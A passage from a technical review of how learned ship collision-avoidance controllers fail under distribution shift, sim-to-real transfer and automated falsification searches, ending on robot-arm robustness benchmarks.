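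The controller had no difficulty with the fjord's real coastline, although it had never encountered land of such shapes and sizes. Even in Froan, the ship followed its route between the islands as long as it was alone. It had trouble when it met another ship in narrow water. During training, it could always leave its path, sail around an obstacle and return. Land in Froan blocked this detour, and the ship got lost while trying to reach its goal by another route. The successful Froan track that Meyer and colleagues published comes from a run in which the ship met no other vessel after entering the final narrow stretch.

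The controller could handle either land or ships, and its training included both, but never land that took away the room it needed to avoid a ship. A developer who tested terrain and traffic separately would have passed it on both. Testing combinations would help, but even ten conditions that can each be present or absent form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

Meyer and colleagues call the mismatch with training the likely main explanation. They are probably right, but they did not test this by retraining the ship in narrow channels. The policy's design may also have contributed, because it has no chart or memory and so has no record of the dead ends it has already tried. The researchers had tried a network with memory, but it failed to learn to avoid even stationary obstacles. Without memory, the ship might get lost in Froan however much it practiced in straits. It is also unclear how often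 the ship got lost, because the fjord results are tracks on a chart rather than success rates.

### Perfect scores in isolated encounters

*Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* replaces the same research group's earlier reward for avoiding other ships with a penalty based on a collision-risk index between 0 and 1. How close and how soon the ships will pass each other makes up 30 percent of the index, their current distance 30 percent, the other ship's bearing 20 percent, and how directly it is approaching 20 percent. The group trained the controller in the same kind of artificial sea for about 4,000 episodes, until collisions had nearly disappeared.

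The researchers then tested the controller in head-on encounters and in crossings from either side, varying the other ship's course slightly. It behaved correctly in all 100 episodes, but they warned that this did not guarantee correct behaviour in more complex situations.

Even for simple encounters, 100 successes don't rule out occasional failures. A controller that fails 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of succeeding 100 times in a row. More importantly, each test involved only one other ship. The controller receives the velocity of only the nearest ship in each of its nine sectors, so it cannot tell when a second ship is in the same sector. Repeating tests with one other ship can't expose this defect. The controller also gets no information about a ship's size.

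Back in the fjord, the new controller found another way through Froan when its planned path was impassable. The evidence is again a single track, so it's unclear whether the new reward fixed the earlier problem or the ship met easier traffic.

### More sensor noise than in training

Sensor noise is easier to increase gradually than geography is to change, so it is useful for testing how a controller behaves as conditions move away from training. Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris (2024), in *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships*, simulated a 175-metre container ship travelling at about 20 knots towards a stationary obstacle, a circle with a radius of 100 metres on the ship's planned path. The ship detected the obstacle from up to 1,341 metres away by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In each training episode, the simulator drew a noise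 variance between 0 and 25 square metres and added random errors with that variance to the lidar's distance readings.

The researchers trained two controllers and gave only one of them the noise variance as an extra input. They then raised the variance above 25 until a controller broke one of two limits. The ship had to be within 12.7 metres (half its width) of its planned path when it first detected the obstacle, and it had to stay more than 12.7 metres from the obstacle.

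The abstract reports robustness "up to 132%" for the informed controller and "only up to 76%" for the other. These figures measure how far the variance could rise above its trained maximum of 25 before each controller reached its limit, which was 58 for the informed controller and 44 for the uninformed one. Variance is in squared metres, so the percentages make the increases in error look larger than they are. The standard deviation, which gives the typical size of an error in metres, rose from 5 to 7.6 (52 percent) for the informed controller and to 6.6 (33 percent) for the uninformed one.

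The two percentages also refer to different failures. The informed controller broke the limit on path-keeping, because it began to stray before it had detected anything. It never broke the limit on distance from the obstacle. The uninformed controller kept to its path but broke the distance limit. The closest distances were:

| Noise variance (m²) | Standard deviation (m) | Informed controller (m) | Uninformed controller (m) |
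|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.4 | 31.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 38.3 | 23.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 42.9 | 19.6 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 50.2 | 17.0 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 53.6 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 58.1 | 11.4 |

These distances kept changing gradually past a variance of 25, where the training range ends. The informed controller had learned to keep farther away when readings were less reliable, and it continued to do so beyond the range. The uninformed controller's margin was already shrinking within the range and kept shrinking beyond it. Path-keeping changed less gradually. The informed controller's deviation before detection grew from 2.0 metres at a variance of 40 to 4.6 at 50, which gave little warning of the jump to 14.6 at 60.

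The 76 percent is also questionable because the closest distances appear to come from the noisy lidar readings themselves. The lowest of many noisy readings falls as noise rises, even if the ship's track does not change. The uninformed controller made much the same manoeuvre at every noise level, so its true distance from the obstacle should have stayed about the same too. The table fits this explanation well, since the uninformed controller's figure is between 2.6 and 2.9 standard deviations below its noise-free value at every noise level. Its ship may therefore have come no closer to the obstacle as noise rose. The informed controller's margin grew in spite of this effect, which makes its result stronger than it looks.

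Lee and colleagues also gave the informed controller a false noise level. Its manoeuvre then depended far more on the stated level than on the actual one. When the noise was heavy but the stated variance was zero, it turned roughly as if the sensor were perfect, apart from some erratic rudder movement. The extra input helps only if another program estimates the noise correctly, and the conditions may be unfamiliar to that program too.

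These results all come from increasing a disturbance that was already present in training. Lee and colleagues point out that water droplets can absorb a lidar beam or reflect it back, so that points appear where there is no object. Thick fog is therefore a different kind of disturbance from a larger random error, and these results provide little evidence about its effects.

### Failures in familiar conditions

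A controller can fail in a new place for reasons other than distributional shift. An experiment by Lesy, Herremans and colleagues (2026), reported in *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)*, helps check whether shift is to blame. They used ASVSim, an open-source simulator for ports and inland waterways, to train a controller for a small passenger ferry, which had to follow a channel past buoys and moving vessels to a goal. A program generated a new port layout every ten episodes and placed new obstacles in every episode, so the controller practised in about 500 layouts over 5,000 episodes.

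By the end of training, the ferry reached its goal in about 60 percent of episodes. In 250 episodes across 25 new layouts, ten in each, it succeeded in 57.2 percent and collided in the other 42.8 percent. If it would still have failed about 40 percent of the time in its training layouts, the new layouts account for only about 3 points of the 42.8 percent failure rate. That difference may be due to chance, because the margin of error for 250 episodes is about 6 points.

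Lesy and colleagues found that the ferry mainly hit obstacles that the program had placed close to it or directly ahead. The controller could use only a rear thruster, could not reverse, and could turn the thruster by only 4 percent of its full angle to either side, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable.

The reward may also have contributed. The controller gained 500 points for arriving, lost 100 for colliding, and lost at most 80 for running out of time. Ignoring the points for progress, continuing scored better on average than waiting unless the risk of a collision was above about 97 percent. Lesy and colleagues expect that a better reward or more thrusters could improve the result.

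The 25 new layouts came from the same program as the training layouts, so by the definition used here the distribution had not shifted, and the result doesn't show that shift is harmless. The test shows that the ferry's controller hadn't simply memorized its channels, but it reveals little about how the ferry would do in a real harbour. The training figure of 60 percent is useful as a baseline. Without it, 107 collisions in 250 unfamiliar episodes would look like strong evidence of a failure to generalize. Meyer and colleagues give no such baseline for ships met in narrow water, and their explanation would be more convincing with one.

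### From the simulator to the water

A policy that works in a simulator often works less well on a real vessel. Engineers call this the sim-to-real gap. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, cite surveys that attribute the gap to differences in sensing, in actuation (how commands become thrust and steering), and in motion that the simulator does not model.

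Even a detailed simulator differs from real waters in many ways. ASVSim models wind and current, but not waves, pitching or rolling. Its simulated radar picks up no echoes from the sea surface and treats every material as a perfect reflector, so its radar images are cleaner than real ones. These simplifications are reasonable for sheltered waterways, but Lesy and colleagues still consider tests on real vessels necessary before anyone uses an algorithm developed in the simulator.

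The gap between simulation and reality is wider for some parts of a system than for others. Lesy and colleagues took an image-recognition program trained only on real pictures and ran it on simulated ones from a single voyage. It separated water, sky and obstacles almost perfectly. The area it marked as water overlapped 99 percent with the correct area, and the figure for obstacles was 94 percent. Lesy and colleagues did not answer the more important question for developers, which is whether a program trained on simulated pictures would do as well on real ones.

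Better simulators narrow the gap, but nobody can measure every property of a ship and the sea. Domain randomization takes a different approach: it varies the simulator so widely that the real vessel resembles one more variation. Let ξ stand for everything the developer varies, such as the current, the ship's mass and the delay between a command and its effect. Let J(π, ξ) be the expected total reward of a policy π under those conditions. Ordinary training fixes one set of conditions, ξ₀, and looks for the policy with the highest J(π, ξ₀). Domain randomization draws a new ξ for every episode and looks for the policy with the highest average,

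E[J(π, ξ)]

over all the draws. The real ship has some values of its own. If they lie well inside the range of the draws, the real ship is no longer out-of-distribution in those respects.

A policy can do well on this average by being cautious enough to cope with every draw, or by identifying the conditions it is in, which requires some memory. In Simchowitz and colleagues' one-dimensional example, x_next = sρx + u, no single steering rule u = kx suits both signs of s. If a simulator draws s at random for each episode, a policy without memory must still use the same k for both signs. A policy that stores the last offset and control can calculate s = (x_next − u)/(ρx) after a single step off the track and steer correctly from then on.

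Developers can vary only what the simulator represents, so varying the current would not have prepared Meyer and colleagues' ship for Froan. The method also maximizes an average over the sampled conditions, so rarely sampled conditions have little effect on training.

### A 17-ton vessel

Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Sea*, trained a policy entirely in simulation and then let it steer a 17-ton unmanned vessel at sea. They describe this as the first successful trial of its kind, to their knowledge, on a vessel of that size. The two training maps were each 2 kilometres square. One showed a coast with fish-farming areas that the ship had to avoid, and the other showed a port behind a breakwater with a narrow opening. The simulation also included three stationary obstacles and three that moved along set routes at constant speed.

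The policy chooses one of 18 headings, and a conventional autopilot carries out the choice. Before the policy chooses, a separate filter removes any heading that would bring the ship too close to an obstacle within the next few steps. The policy has two networks. One processes a series of past observations, which gives the policy memory, and the other processes a map-like picture of the surroundings.

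For domain randomization, Cui and colleagues added small errors to the sensor data and the transmitted commands, but they considered the current most important. In each training episode, the simulator sampled the current's main direction and peak strength. The current then varied between 80 and 100 percent of that peak, with a small random disturbance added.

In simulation, the full policy brought the ship to its goal in 93 percent of test runs on the coastal map and 90 percent on the port map. The rates were 83 and 77 percent for a learned controller with a reward based on the COLREGs, and 70 and 67 percent for a conventional planner without learning. At sea, at a fixed speed of 10 knots and with no further training, the full policy took the vessel to its goal smoothly and without a collision.

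Cui and colleagues also tried two reduced versions at sea. A policy trained without domain randomization made the vessel swing rapidly from side to side. They conclude that the policy had overfitted to the simulator's idealized motion. A policy with randomization but without memory did much worse, steering erratically and colliding. The filter failed to prevent this because it assumes that a ship immediately moves in a straight line on its new heading, but a 17-ton vessel takes time to turn. This result agrees with the one-dimensional example, in which varied training helps little if the policy cannot tell the variations apart.

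The ship's motion, the water, the sensors and some of the traffic were new to the policy in this trial, but the coastlines and fixed obstacles were virtual and followed the layout of the training maps. Cui and colleagues also set the coordinates so that every run began at the same point on the map. Other vessels in the area were real, and the policy received their positions through AIS. A qualified operator stood by in the cabin, ready to take over. The results are again example tracks, so they show that the transfer can work but not how often it does.

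### A boat that collects floating waste

Batista and colleagues measured the gap more directly. Their vessel is a 1.35-metre, 36-kilogram catamaran that catches floating waste between its hulls. The policy is tiny by current standards, with two layers of 64 units and eight input numbers, including the boat's speed, the distance and direction of the target, and the previous thruster commands. Training took about ten minutes. A run counts as a success if the centre of the boat passes within 15 centimetres of the target.

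A camera complicates the comparison between simulator and lake, because a failure on the water could come from glare as easily as from the boat's motion. For part of the trials, Batista and colleagues therefore replaced the camera with a program that generated target positions and could add the kinds of error a real camera makes. They ran the same targets in a second simulator and on the real boat. Because the program was the same in both, any difference had to come mainly from the boat's motion, its thrusters or timing.

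Batista and colleagues made such comparisons under 14 kinds of disturbance. The real boat still passed within centimetres of its targets, and the policy worked well under the disturbances they tried. The complete system, using its real camera, also searched for and captured waste over areas of up to 450 square metres. They mention an earlier study that tested the robustness of learned policies in field trials that did not include perception.

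The simulated thrusters were the main source of lost performance. Batista and colleagues had measured how much force each command produced with the boat held still. When they examined the electrical signals to the motors, they found that a controller chip from the manufacturer limits how fast a command can change. Going from full reverse to full ahead takes up to 2 seconds. At 1 metre per second, the boat would travel 2 metres in that time, more than its own length.

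An engineer with the right instrument could find this delay in the workshop, although running the simulator for longer would not have revealed it. Failures of this kind do not appear in training data but are still easy to discover in advance, which affects whether a developer can later claim not to have known about them.

The camera errors were less harmful because they shrank as the boat approached its target. When the boat pitched by 2 degrees or the detector missed the centre of an object by 10 pixels, the estimated position of a target 6 metres away could be wrong by about a metre. Within 2 metres, the error fell below 10 centimetres. The boat could therefore set off in roughly the right direction and correct its course as it came closer. A large ship avoiding a collision does not have this advantage, because it has to commit to a manoeuvre while the other vessel is still far away and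 position errors are largest.

### What small boats and scripted traffic cannot show

Meyer and colleagues argued that results from their 1:70 model of a supply ship should carry over to large ships, since the equations of motion are the same and only the numbers in them differ. This is a good reason to think the training method could work for a large ship, but a weaker reason to trust a policy trained with the model's numbers. By the usual scaling for ship models, events on the model happen √70, or about 8.4, times faster than on the original. A mistake that takes ten seconds to correct on the model would take almost a minute and a half on the full-size ship.

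The container ship that Lee and colleagues simulated displaces roughly 1,300 times as much water as a 17-ton vessel and has little time to avoid a collision. At 20 knots, it covers the range of its lidar in just over two minutes. With the limited rudder angle they allowed, it moves forward about 950 metres while turning 90 degrees. The waste-collecting boat, by contrast, starts at most 10 metres from its target in training and can try again if it misses. Trials on small boats are good at exposing delays, noisy sensors and wrong assumptions about thrust, but they cannot show whether a policy acts early enough for a ship that cannot try again.

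Small boats also make it easy to leave out other traffic. The waste-collecting boat had no obstacles to avoid. The simulated studies included other ships, but these sailed in straight lines, followed loops or replayed old tracks regardless of what the controller did.

Like the replayed ships in the Singapore anchorages, scripted traffic can make a controller look worse than it is, but it can also make one look better. A real crew that sees a strange manoeuvre may respond with one of its own, and two ships trying to avoid each other can turn the same way. Scripted ships never react like this, so the controller gets no practice with the misunderstandings that the COLREGs are meant to prevent.

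Simulated traffic that always behaves the same way is worst for learning Rule 17, under which the stand-on ship initially keeps its course and speed while the other ship gives way. A controller trained with ships that always give way is unprepared for one that doesn't. If the ships never give way, a controller that keeps its course will be hit, so it learns to get out of the way every time. A useful test needs traffic that responds to the controller's actions and usually gives way, but sometimes does so late and occasionally not at all.

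Sea trials with real traffic would supply some of these reactions, but only the ordinary ones, because no responsible operator would ask a ferry to turn the wrong way in front of an experimental vessel. Thirty passages would also be expensive for a large ship, and even if none failed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 percent. A controller that fails on 10 percent of passages has about a 4 percent chance of completing thirty in a row (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Developers therefore have to search for rare, dangerous encounters in the simulator.

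## Automated searches for the situations in which a controller fails

No developer can simulate every encounter. Describing one other ship on a steady course takes at least four numbers: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. If each number can take eleven values, two other ships give 11⁸ (about 214 million) combinations, even if neither changes course.

Falsification is an automated search for situations in which a controller breaks a stated rule. It uses the result of each simulation to choose the next, so it needs far fewer simulations than a search that ignores earlier results. The developer has to supply a rule that a computer can check, a score that falls as the controller comes closer to breaking the rule, and an optimizer that changes the situation to lower the score.

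### From a collision rule to a score

Müller and colleagues express the duty to give way as a formula of the form

G(E → F₁M ∧ F₂C)

E means that an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, M that the ship has turned by at least 20 degrees, and C that it is off the collision course. G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment within a time window". The window is 75 seconds for the turn and 150 seconds for getting off the collision course. Müller and colleagues define a collision course broadly, as one on which the ships would come within 1,800 metres of each other in the next seven minutes if both kept their course and speed.

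Each elementary statement gets a score that is positive when the statement is true and negative when it is false. For the turn, the score is the actual turn minus 20 degrees, divided by the ship's fastest turning rate of about 0.86 degrees per second. A turn of 26 degrees scores +7, a turn of 14 degrees scores −7, and no turn scores about −23. The score is roughly how many seconds the ship would need, turning as fast as it can, to change whether the statement is true. Distances and speeds are converted to seconds in a similar way. Without this conversion, a margin of 500 metres would always outweigh one of 6 degrees.

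A few fixed rules then combine these numbers into a score for the whole formula:

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| not A | the score of A with its sign reversed |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A at some moment in a window | the highest score of A in that window |
| A at every moment | the lowest score of A over the whole passage |

Suppose a ship turns by only 14 degrees (−7) but gets off the collision course with some margin (+5). The duty requires both a large enough turn and getting off the collision course, so the ship scores −7 and has broken the rule, even though the two vessels pass at a safe distance. A violation in these experiments is therefore often much less serious than a collision.

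Because a scenario without an encounter satisfies the formula automatically, Müller and colleagues compute two scores, one for how far the scenario is from becoming an encounter and one for how well the ship performs its duty. They also add a large constant to the score of every scenario without an encounter, so the optimizer must produce an encounter before it can improve the score by making the controller mishandle it.

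### Moving the other ship

The optimizer chooses 160 numbers for a 20-minute passage: the other ship's acceleration and turning at each of 80 steps of 15 seconds. One of the three optimizers in the study, an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidate manoeuvres from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates them all, and moves the distribution towards those with the lowest scores. It repeats this until the controller breaks the rule or it has run 320 simulations. CMA-ES needs only the score of each run, so it also works on a controller whose internal design is secret.

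An optimizer free to steer the other ship would ram it into the controlled ship. Müller and colleagues prevent this by having the simulator steer the other ship once an encounter begins. If the other ship is the stand-on vessel, it holds its course and speed. If the two ships meet head-on, it turns about 20 degrees to starboard. The optimizer can therefore choose when, where and how fast the other ship approaches, but cannot make it steer improperly.

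The search is also limited to two ships. With three, the controlled ship might have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and turn for another that is crossing, so the optimizer could find violations that no controller could avoid.

Automated searches become more worthwhile as the controller improves. If a controller fails in one random scenario out of 20, random testing finds a failure about every 20 simulations, and an automated search saves few simulations. If it fails in one out of 10,000, random testing needs about 10,000 simulations per failure. A search by Müller and colleagues' method uses at most 320 simulations, although it may not find a failure.

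### What random traffic concealed

Müller and colleagues trained an ordinary controller on random traffic, repeating the training with ten random seeds. They had tuned the training settings over 90 trial runs to make this baseline as strong as possible. They then tested it on 10,000 random traffic scenarios and 10,000 scenarios from their searches.

The controller's 95.7 percent compliance on random traffic hides the 78.3 percent where the rule applied, because the rule applied in only 21.0 percent of those scenarios. The other 79.0 percent counted as compliant automatically, so the overall figure should be

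79.0 + 21.0 × 0.783 = 95.4

The small difference from 95.7 probably arises because the published percentages are averages over ten training runs, and multiplying averages does not give exactly the average of the products.

In the searched-for scenarios, the rule applied in 66.1 percent of cases and the controller complied in 35.9 percent of those. The same calculation gives

33.9 + 66.1 × 0.359 = 57.6

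which is the published overall figure. Violations rose from about 4 to about 42 percent of all scenarios. The rule applied about three times as often, and when it applied, the controller broke it about three times as often.

Most of the 95.7 percent thus came from situations without an encounter. Even the 78.3 percent came from encounters that arose by chance, and it fell by more than half when an optimizer chose the approach, although the other ship still obeyed its own rules. Many of the violations were also by a wide margin. In both test sets, some scores clustered around −20, close to the value for a ship that never turns. According to Müller and colleagues, the controller in these cases did not try to manoeuvre and headed for its goal at the risk of a collision.

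The 35.9 percent was measured on approaches that an optimizer had selected, so it does not estimate how the controller would do in real traffic at sea. The hard scenarios came from searches against other controllers at various stages of their training, and some of those searches had ended without finding a violation. A search against the finished baseline would probably have found harder scenarios.

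### Training on the failures

The hard scenarios existed because Müller and colleagues also used falsification for training. In each round, they ran 16 searches against the current version of a controller, added the results to a pool of 1,024 scenarios in place of the oldest ones, and trained the controller on random draws from the pool. They did this separately with each of their three optimizers, and the results were similar:

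| | Random traffic: ordinary controller | Random traffic: trained on failures | Searched-for: ordinary controller | Searched-for: trained on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied (%) | 21.0 | 33–38 | 66.1 | 47–50 |
| Complied when it applied (%) | 78.3 | 89–90 | 35.9 | 72–73 |
| Complied overall (%) | 95.7 | 96–97 | 57.6 | 87 |

Compliance doubled in the hard cases where the rule applied, but this comparison favours the new controllers because the hard test set came from the pools on which they had trained. The random traffic gives a fairer test because the baseline had trained on it. There, the new controllers broke the rule in about 10 percent of applicable encounters, compared with 22 percent for the baseline.

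However, the new controllers also got into more encounters, so their violations as a share of all random scenarios fell only from 4.3 percent to between 3.4 and 3.7 percent. The improvement would be much smaller per voyage than per encounter.

The new controllers also reached their goal in only about 45 percent of random scenarios, against 75.1 percent for the baseline. Müller and colleagues see this as a trade-off between obeying the rules and making progress, and in sample encounters the new controllers made larger evasive turns. Some of the missed goals may only be late arrivals. The goal lies 8 to 12 kilometres away, and a scenario lasts 20 minutes. At 10 metres per second, the top of the normal speed range, a ship needs all 20 minutes to cover 12 kilometres, so it has no time for a detour on the longest passages. Still, a controller that misses its goal in more than half of scenarios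 is not ready for service, even if it gives way well.

### Stress-testing a passenger ferry

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Researchers introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and its results later contributed to that system's certification. A learning program, the adversary, chooses a disturbance x at each step, such as another vessel's speed and heading. Its aim is to make

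p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T)

as large as possible, provided that the run ends in a failure. Here p(x) is how probable the tester considers each disturbance. In practice, the adversary receives log p(x) as its reward at every step, which penalizes improbable moves, and a large bonus for a failure. If the run ends without a failure, it loses points in proportion to how far the system was from one.

Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, applied this method to an earlier version of the navigation system of milliAmpere 2, a small electric ferry in Trondheim. Over three weeks in September 2022, the ferry carried about 1,500 passengers on 400 public crossings without a crew at the controls.

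Engineers wrote the ferry's planner rather than training it. The planner keeps the ferry on a fixed path and avoids other vessels only by changing speed, between 0.2 metres per second astern and 1.2 ahead. It draws a diamond-shaped forbidden region around each vessel and uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to find a sequence of speeds that avoids every region. It updates its estimate of the other vessels' positions every four seconds.

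At first, most of the failures the search found were collisions in which another vessel rammed the stationary ferry. Vatle and colleagues did not consider these the planner's fault, so they redefined a failure as a collision that occurs while the ferry is moving. Under the new definition, the adversary produced 4,493 failures in 50,000 runs. A second version, which could choose only the seed of the simulator's random-number generator and could not observe the simulator's internal state, produced 4,035. The similar counts suggest that an outside tester could run such a search without access to the manufacturer's design.

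The adversary was trying to cause failures and could repeat whatever had worked before, so these rates of 9 and 8 percent are not failure rates for the ferry. A "collision" also meant only that the ferry had entered a diamond extending 22.5 metres from the other vessel on most sides and 32.5 metres ahead of it. The diamond allows for the size of both vessels and includes a safety margin, so some of these events would have been close passes.

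In one failure, a vessel heading almost due west turned almost due south, towards the ferry, 53 seconds into the run. They collided seven seconds later. In that time, the planner received at most two new position estimates, and the ferry could have moved at most 8.4 metres along its path, even at top speed. In another failure, two vessels approached from opposite sides and the planner chose to pass behind one of them. That vessel then changed course between two position updates and blocked the ferry's way.

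This planner has no training distribution, so no situation can be out-of-distribution for it. Its failures come from design decisions, such as keeping to a fixed path and updating every four seconds. A learned controller with the same restrictions would probably fail in the same encounters, so a learned controller's failure in an unusual situation is not enough to show that its training is to blame.

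Müller and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence on that point. Their controllers shared the same network design, reward and training settings, and differed only in the scenarios they practised, so the improvement from 36 to about 72 percent in the hard cases must come from the practice. The violations in the remaining 28 percent or so could have other causes, such as the reward, the network or encounters too close for any ship to turn in time.

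### What a search can miss

A search can detect only the kinds of failure that its rule describes. Vatle and colleagues point out that if a stationary object lay in the ferry's path, the planner would stop the ferry and wait, possibly forever. Their search would not detect this, because it looked only for collisions.

An automated search can settle on the first type of failure it finds. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenarios from a distribution, keeps those with the worst results, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. If the distribution is a single bell curve, and the controller mishandles ships approaching from far to port and from far to starboard but handles those in between, the search will usually end up on one side and miss the other. *Use of Falsification to Find Rare Failure Modes* (He, Stilwell and colleagues, 2022) compares several search methods on a ship collision-avoidance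 algorithm and favours a mixture of several bell curves, which can follow more than one group of failures at once.

The choice of search algorithm also affects which failures a search finds. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained adversaries to steer two ships against a third, whose collision-avoidance system responded to danger by turning to starboard. They used 100 starting situations and three learning algorithms, and trained each algorithm five times. On average, the best algorithm caused collisions in 66.8 of the 100 situations and the worst in 51.8. But the worst found a collision that the other two missed, in a situation where the target was much faster than both pursuers. It sent one pursuer on a wide intercepting course and then turned it sharply. In some other situations, none of the algorithms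 found a collision because the geometry made one impossible.

Sitorus and colleagues then changed the system under test so that it turned to port instead. The adversary that had caused 68 collisions against the original system caused only 19 against the new version. After further training against the new version, it caused 55, so the earlier drop was mostly due to the adversary having been trained against the original system, not to port turns being safer. For the same reason, a fixed library of failures from one version of a controller is a weak test of the next.

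These searches also take a lot of computing time. Each training run took about five days or more on 64 processor cores, which limits how often a developer can repeat one after a software update.

A search that finds no violations is hard to interpret. If 10,000 random runs produce no violation, the violation rate in that simulated traffic is below about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. A search of 10,000 runs gives no such bound, because the optimizer does not sample situations at random and may have missed the region where violations occur.

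Torben and colleagues offer a partial solution in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022). They also score each simulation against rules in temporal logic, but then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the scores of untested scenarios and the uncertainty of each estimate. The program uses these estimates to choose its next simulations, and stops when it finds a violation or when the model gives sufficient confidence that none exists. That confidence depends on the score changing fairly smoothly from one scenario to the next. If a learned controller's behaviour changes abruptly, it could have a narrow region of failure between two tested scenarios.

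### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that a system can perform excellently on average and still fail badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

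The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without retraining, so the weakness was not specific to one network. Human experts could learn the method and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help. Since a person can carry out the attack from memory, it doesn't depend on a few finely tuned moves, and the weakness must cover a fairly broad range of positions.

The Go program's failure must come from what it had learned. A ship controller's failure outside its simulator is usually explained by things like fog, sensor noise or unmodelled current, and Go has none of these. Its rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and every move in the attack was legal. A program can have this fault and still be superhuman on average if the positions that expose it seldom arise in ordinary games.

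Testing KataGo against stronger and stronger conventional players would probably not have revealed the problem, since the opponents that beat it were weak. This casts doubt on the practice of testing ships' collision avoidance systems only in the riskiest situations. In *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing*, Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues (2022) generate traffic situations evenly across the possible range, discard the harmless ones, sort the rest into groups and test only the riskiest situation in each group. Conveniently, their method chooses the tests without running the controller, but it assumes that a system that passes the riskiest test in a group will pass the others. That is plausible for a planner that follows one geometric procedure, but a learned controller may handle a close crossing well and mishandle one that looks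 easier.

Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack. Training on known failures can thus leave the underlying fault in place, and a developer who retests only on those failures would not notice. Müller and colleagues repeated their searches in every round of training, which is a better safeguard, but their final controllers still broke the rule in more than a quarter of the hard cases where it applied.

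A weakness that only a determined opponent can expose matters less at sea than in Go, because the crews of other merchant ships also want to avoid a collision. The exception is when someone attacks the ship on purpose.

### Are the discovered encounters realistic?

Engineers may object that no real ship would behave like the ones in the discovered failures. Vatle and colleagues partly agree, describing the other vessels' behaviour as often "irrational" and accepting that the resemblance to real collisions is open to debate. Sitorus and colleagues criticize earlier maritime stress tests for letting the adversary adjust the other ship's motion at short, fixed intervals, which produced jerky tracks and ships that kept steering at their target.

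Their own adversary can choose only a few waypoints for each ship, can change direction by at most 30 degrees at each one, and loses points for abrupt changes from one turn to the next. The resulting tracks look more like those of real ships, but the ships still pursue their target because the adversary gains points for steering towards an interception. The 68 collisions out of 100 would be more informative with a second search, over the target's own commands, for manoeuvres that would have avoided them.

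Adaptive stress testing is meant to favor likely failures, but which failures it finds depends on the probabilities that the tester supplies. Vatle and colleagues treated a vessel's initial heading as the most likely one throughout the run. A vessel that turns early and holds its new course is therefore penalized every second from then on, while one that makes the same turn seven seconds before the collision is penalized only seven times. This may be one reason the search produced late swerves. A real crew that alters course usually stays on the new one, so a better model would penalize the change of heading rather than the time spent on the new heading.

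Müller and colleagues' restriction on the other ship rules out absurd attacks, but it also prevents their search from producing a ship that fails to give way when it should.

*Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) avoids the objection by starting from real collisions. The researchers took 19 cases from South Korean waters between 2019 and 2023, 12 in the open sea and seven in port, and reconstructed the tracks of the ships involved and of others nearby. They then swapped the ships' roles, so that a controller can be tested in either ship's position. Such encounters are clearly possible, but there are few of them, and the selection leaves out fishing vessels, pleasure craft and ships at anchor. Lee, Namgung and Kim recommend these scenarios as a supplement to other kinds of test.

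An automated search shows that a particular controller fails in a particular simulated encounter, which the developer can record and replay. It does not measure how often such a failure would occur, which is what the realism objection is about. The developer still has a documented warning, whether or not a court would treat the failure as foreseeable. A developer who dismisses the warning as unrealistic should be able to explain which feature of the encounter could not occur at sea.

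A developer can also vary the encounter to see how widely the failure occurs. A failure that disappears when the other ship starts 50 metres farther away probably affects few real passages, while one that persists over a wide range of distances, speeds and headings depends little on the exact track the optimizer found. The ferry's planner could only change speed, so it had almost no chance of avoiding the vessel that swerved into the ferry's path with seven seconds to spare. The same turn from farther away, with 30 seconds to spare, would be a fairer test and more common in a busy harbour.

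## Experiments on remedies: broader training, warning monitors and fallback

Even a long search of the simulator misses some failures, so developers also need remedies that don't depend on a list of known failures. They can train the controller on a wider range of conditions, so fewer situations are unfamiliar. They can add a runtime monitor, a separate program that watches the controller in use and warns when failure seems likely. They can also prepare a fallback, a safer behaviour or human takeover that follows a warning. Researchers have tested broad training and monitors mostly on robot arms, which can fail thousands of times at little cost.

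### Does broader training remove failures or move them?

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Developers pretrain them on large datasets and then fine-tune them on demonstrations of particular tasks.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models on simulated tasks, changing one of seven things at a time: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the layout of the objects. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists newer results on the same benchmark. The table shows selected results from both papers, as percentages of tasks completed. With nothing changed, the models in the first five rows each complete more than 91 percent of tasks.

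| Model | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects moved or added | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| π0, second run | 61.0 | 40.8 | 63.5 | 89.3 | 76.4 | 69.4 |
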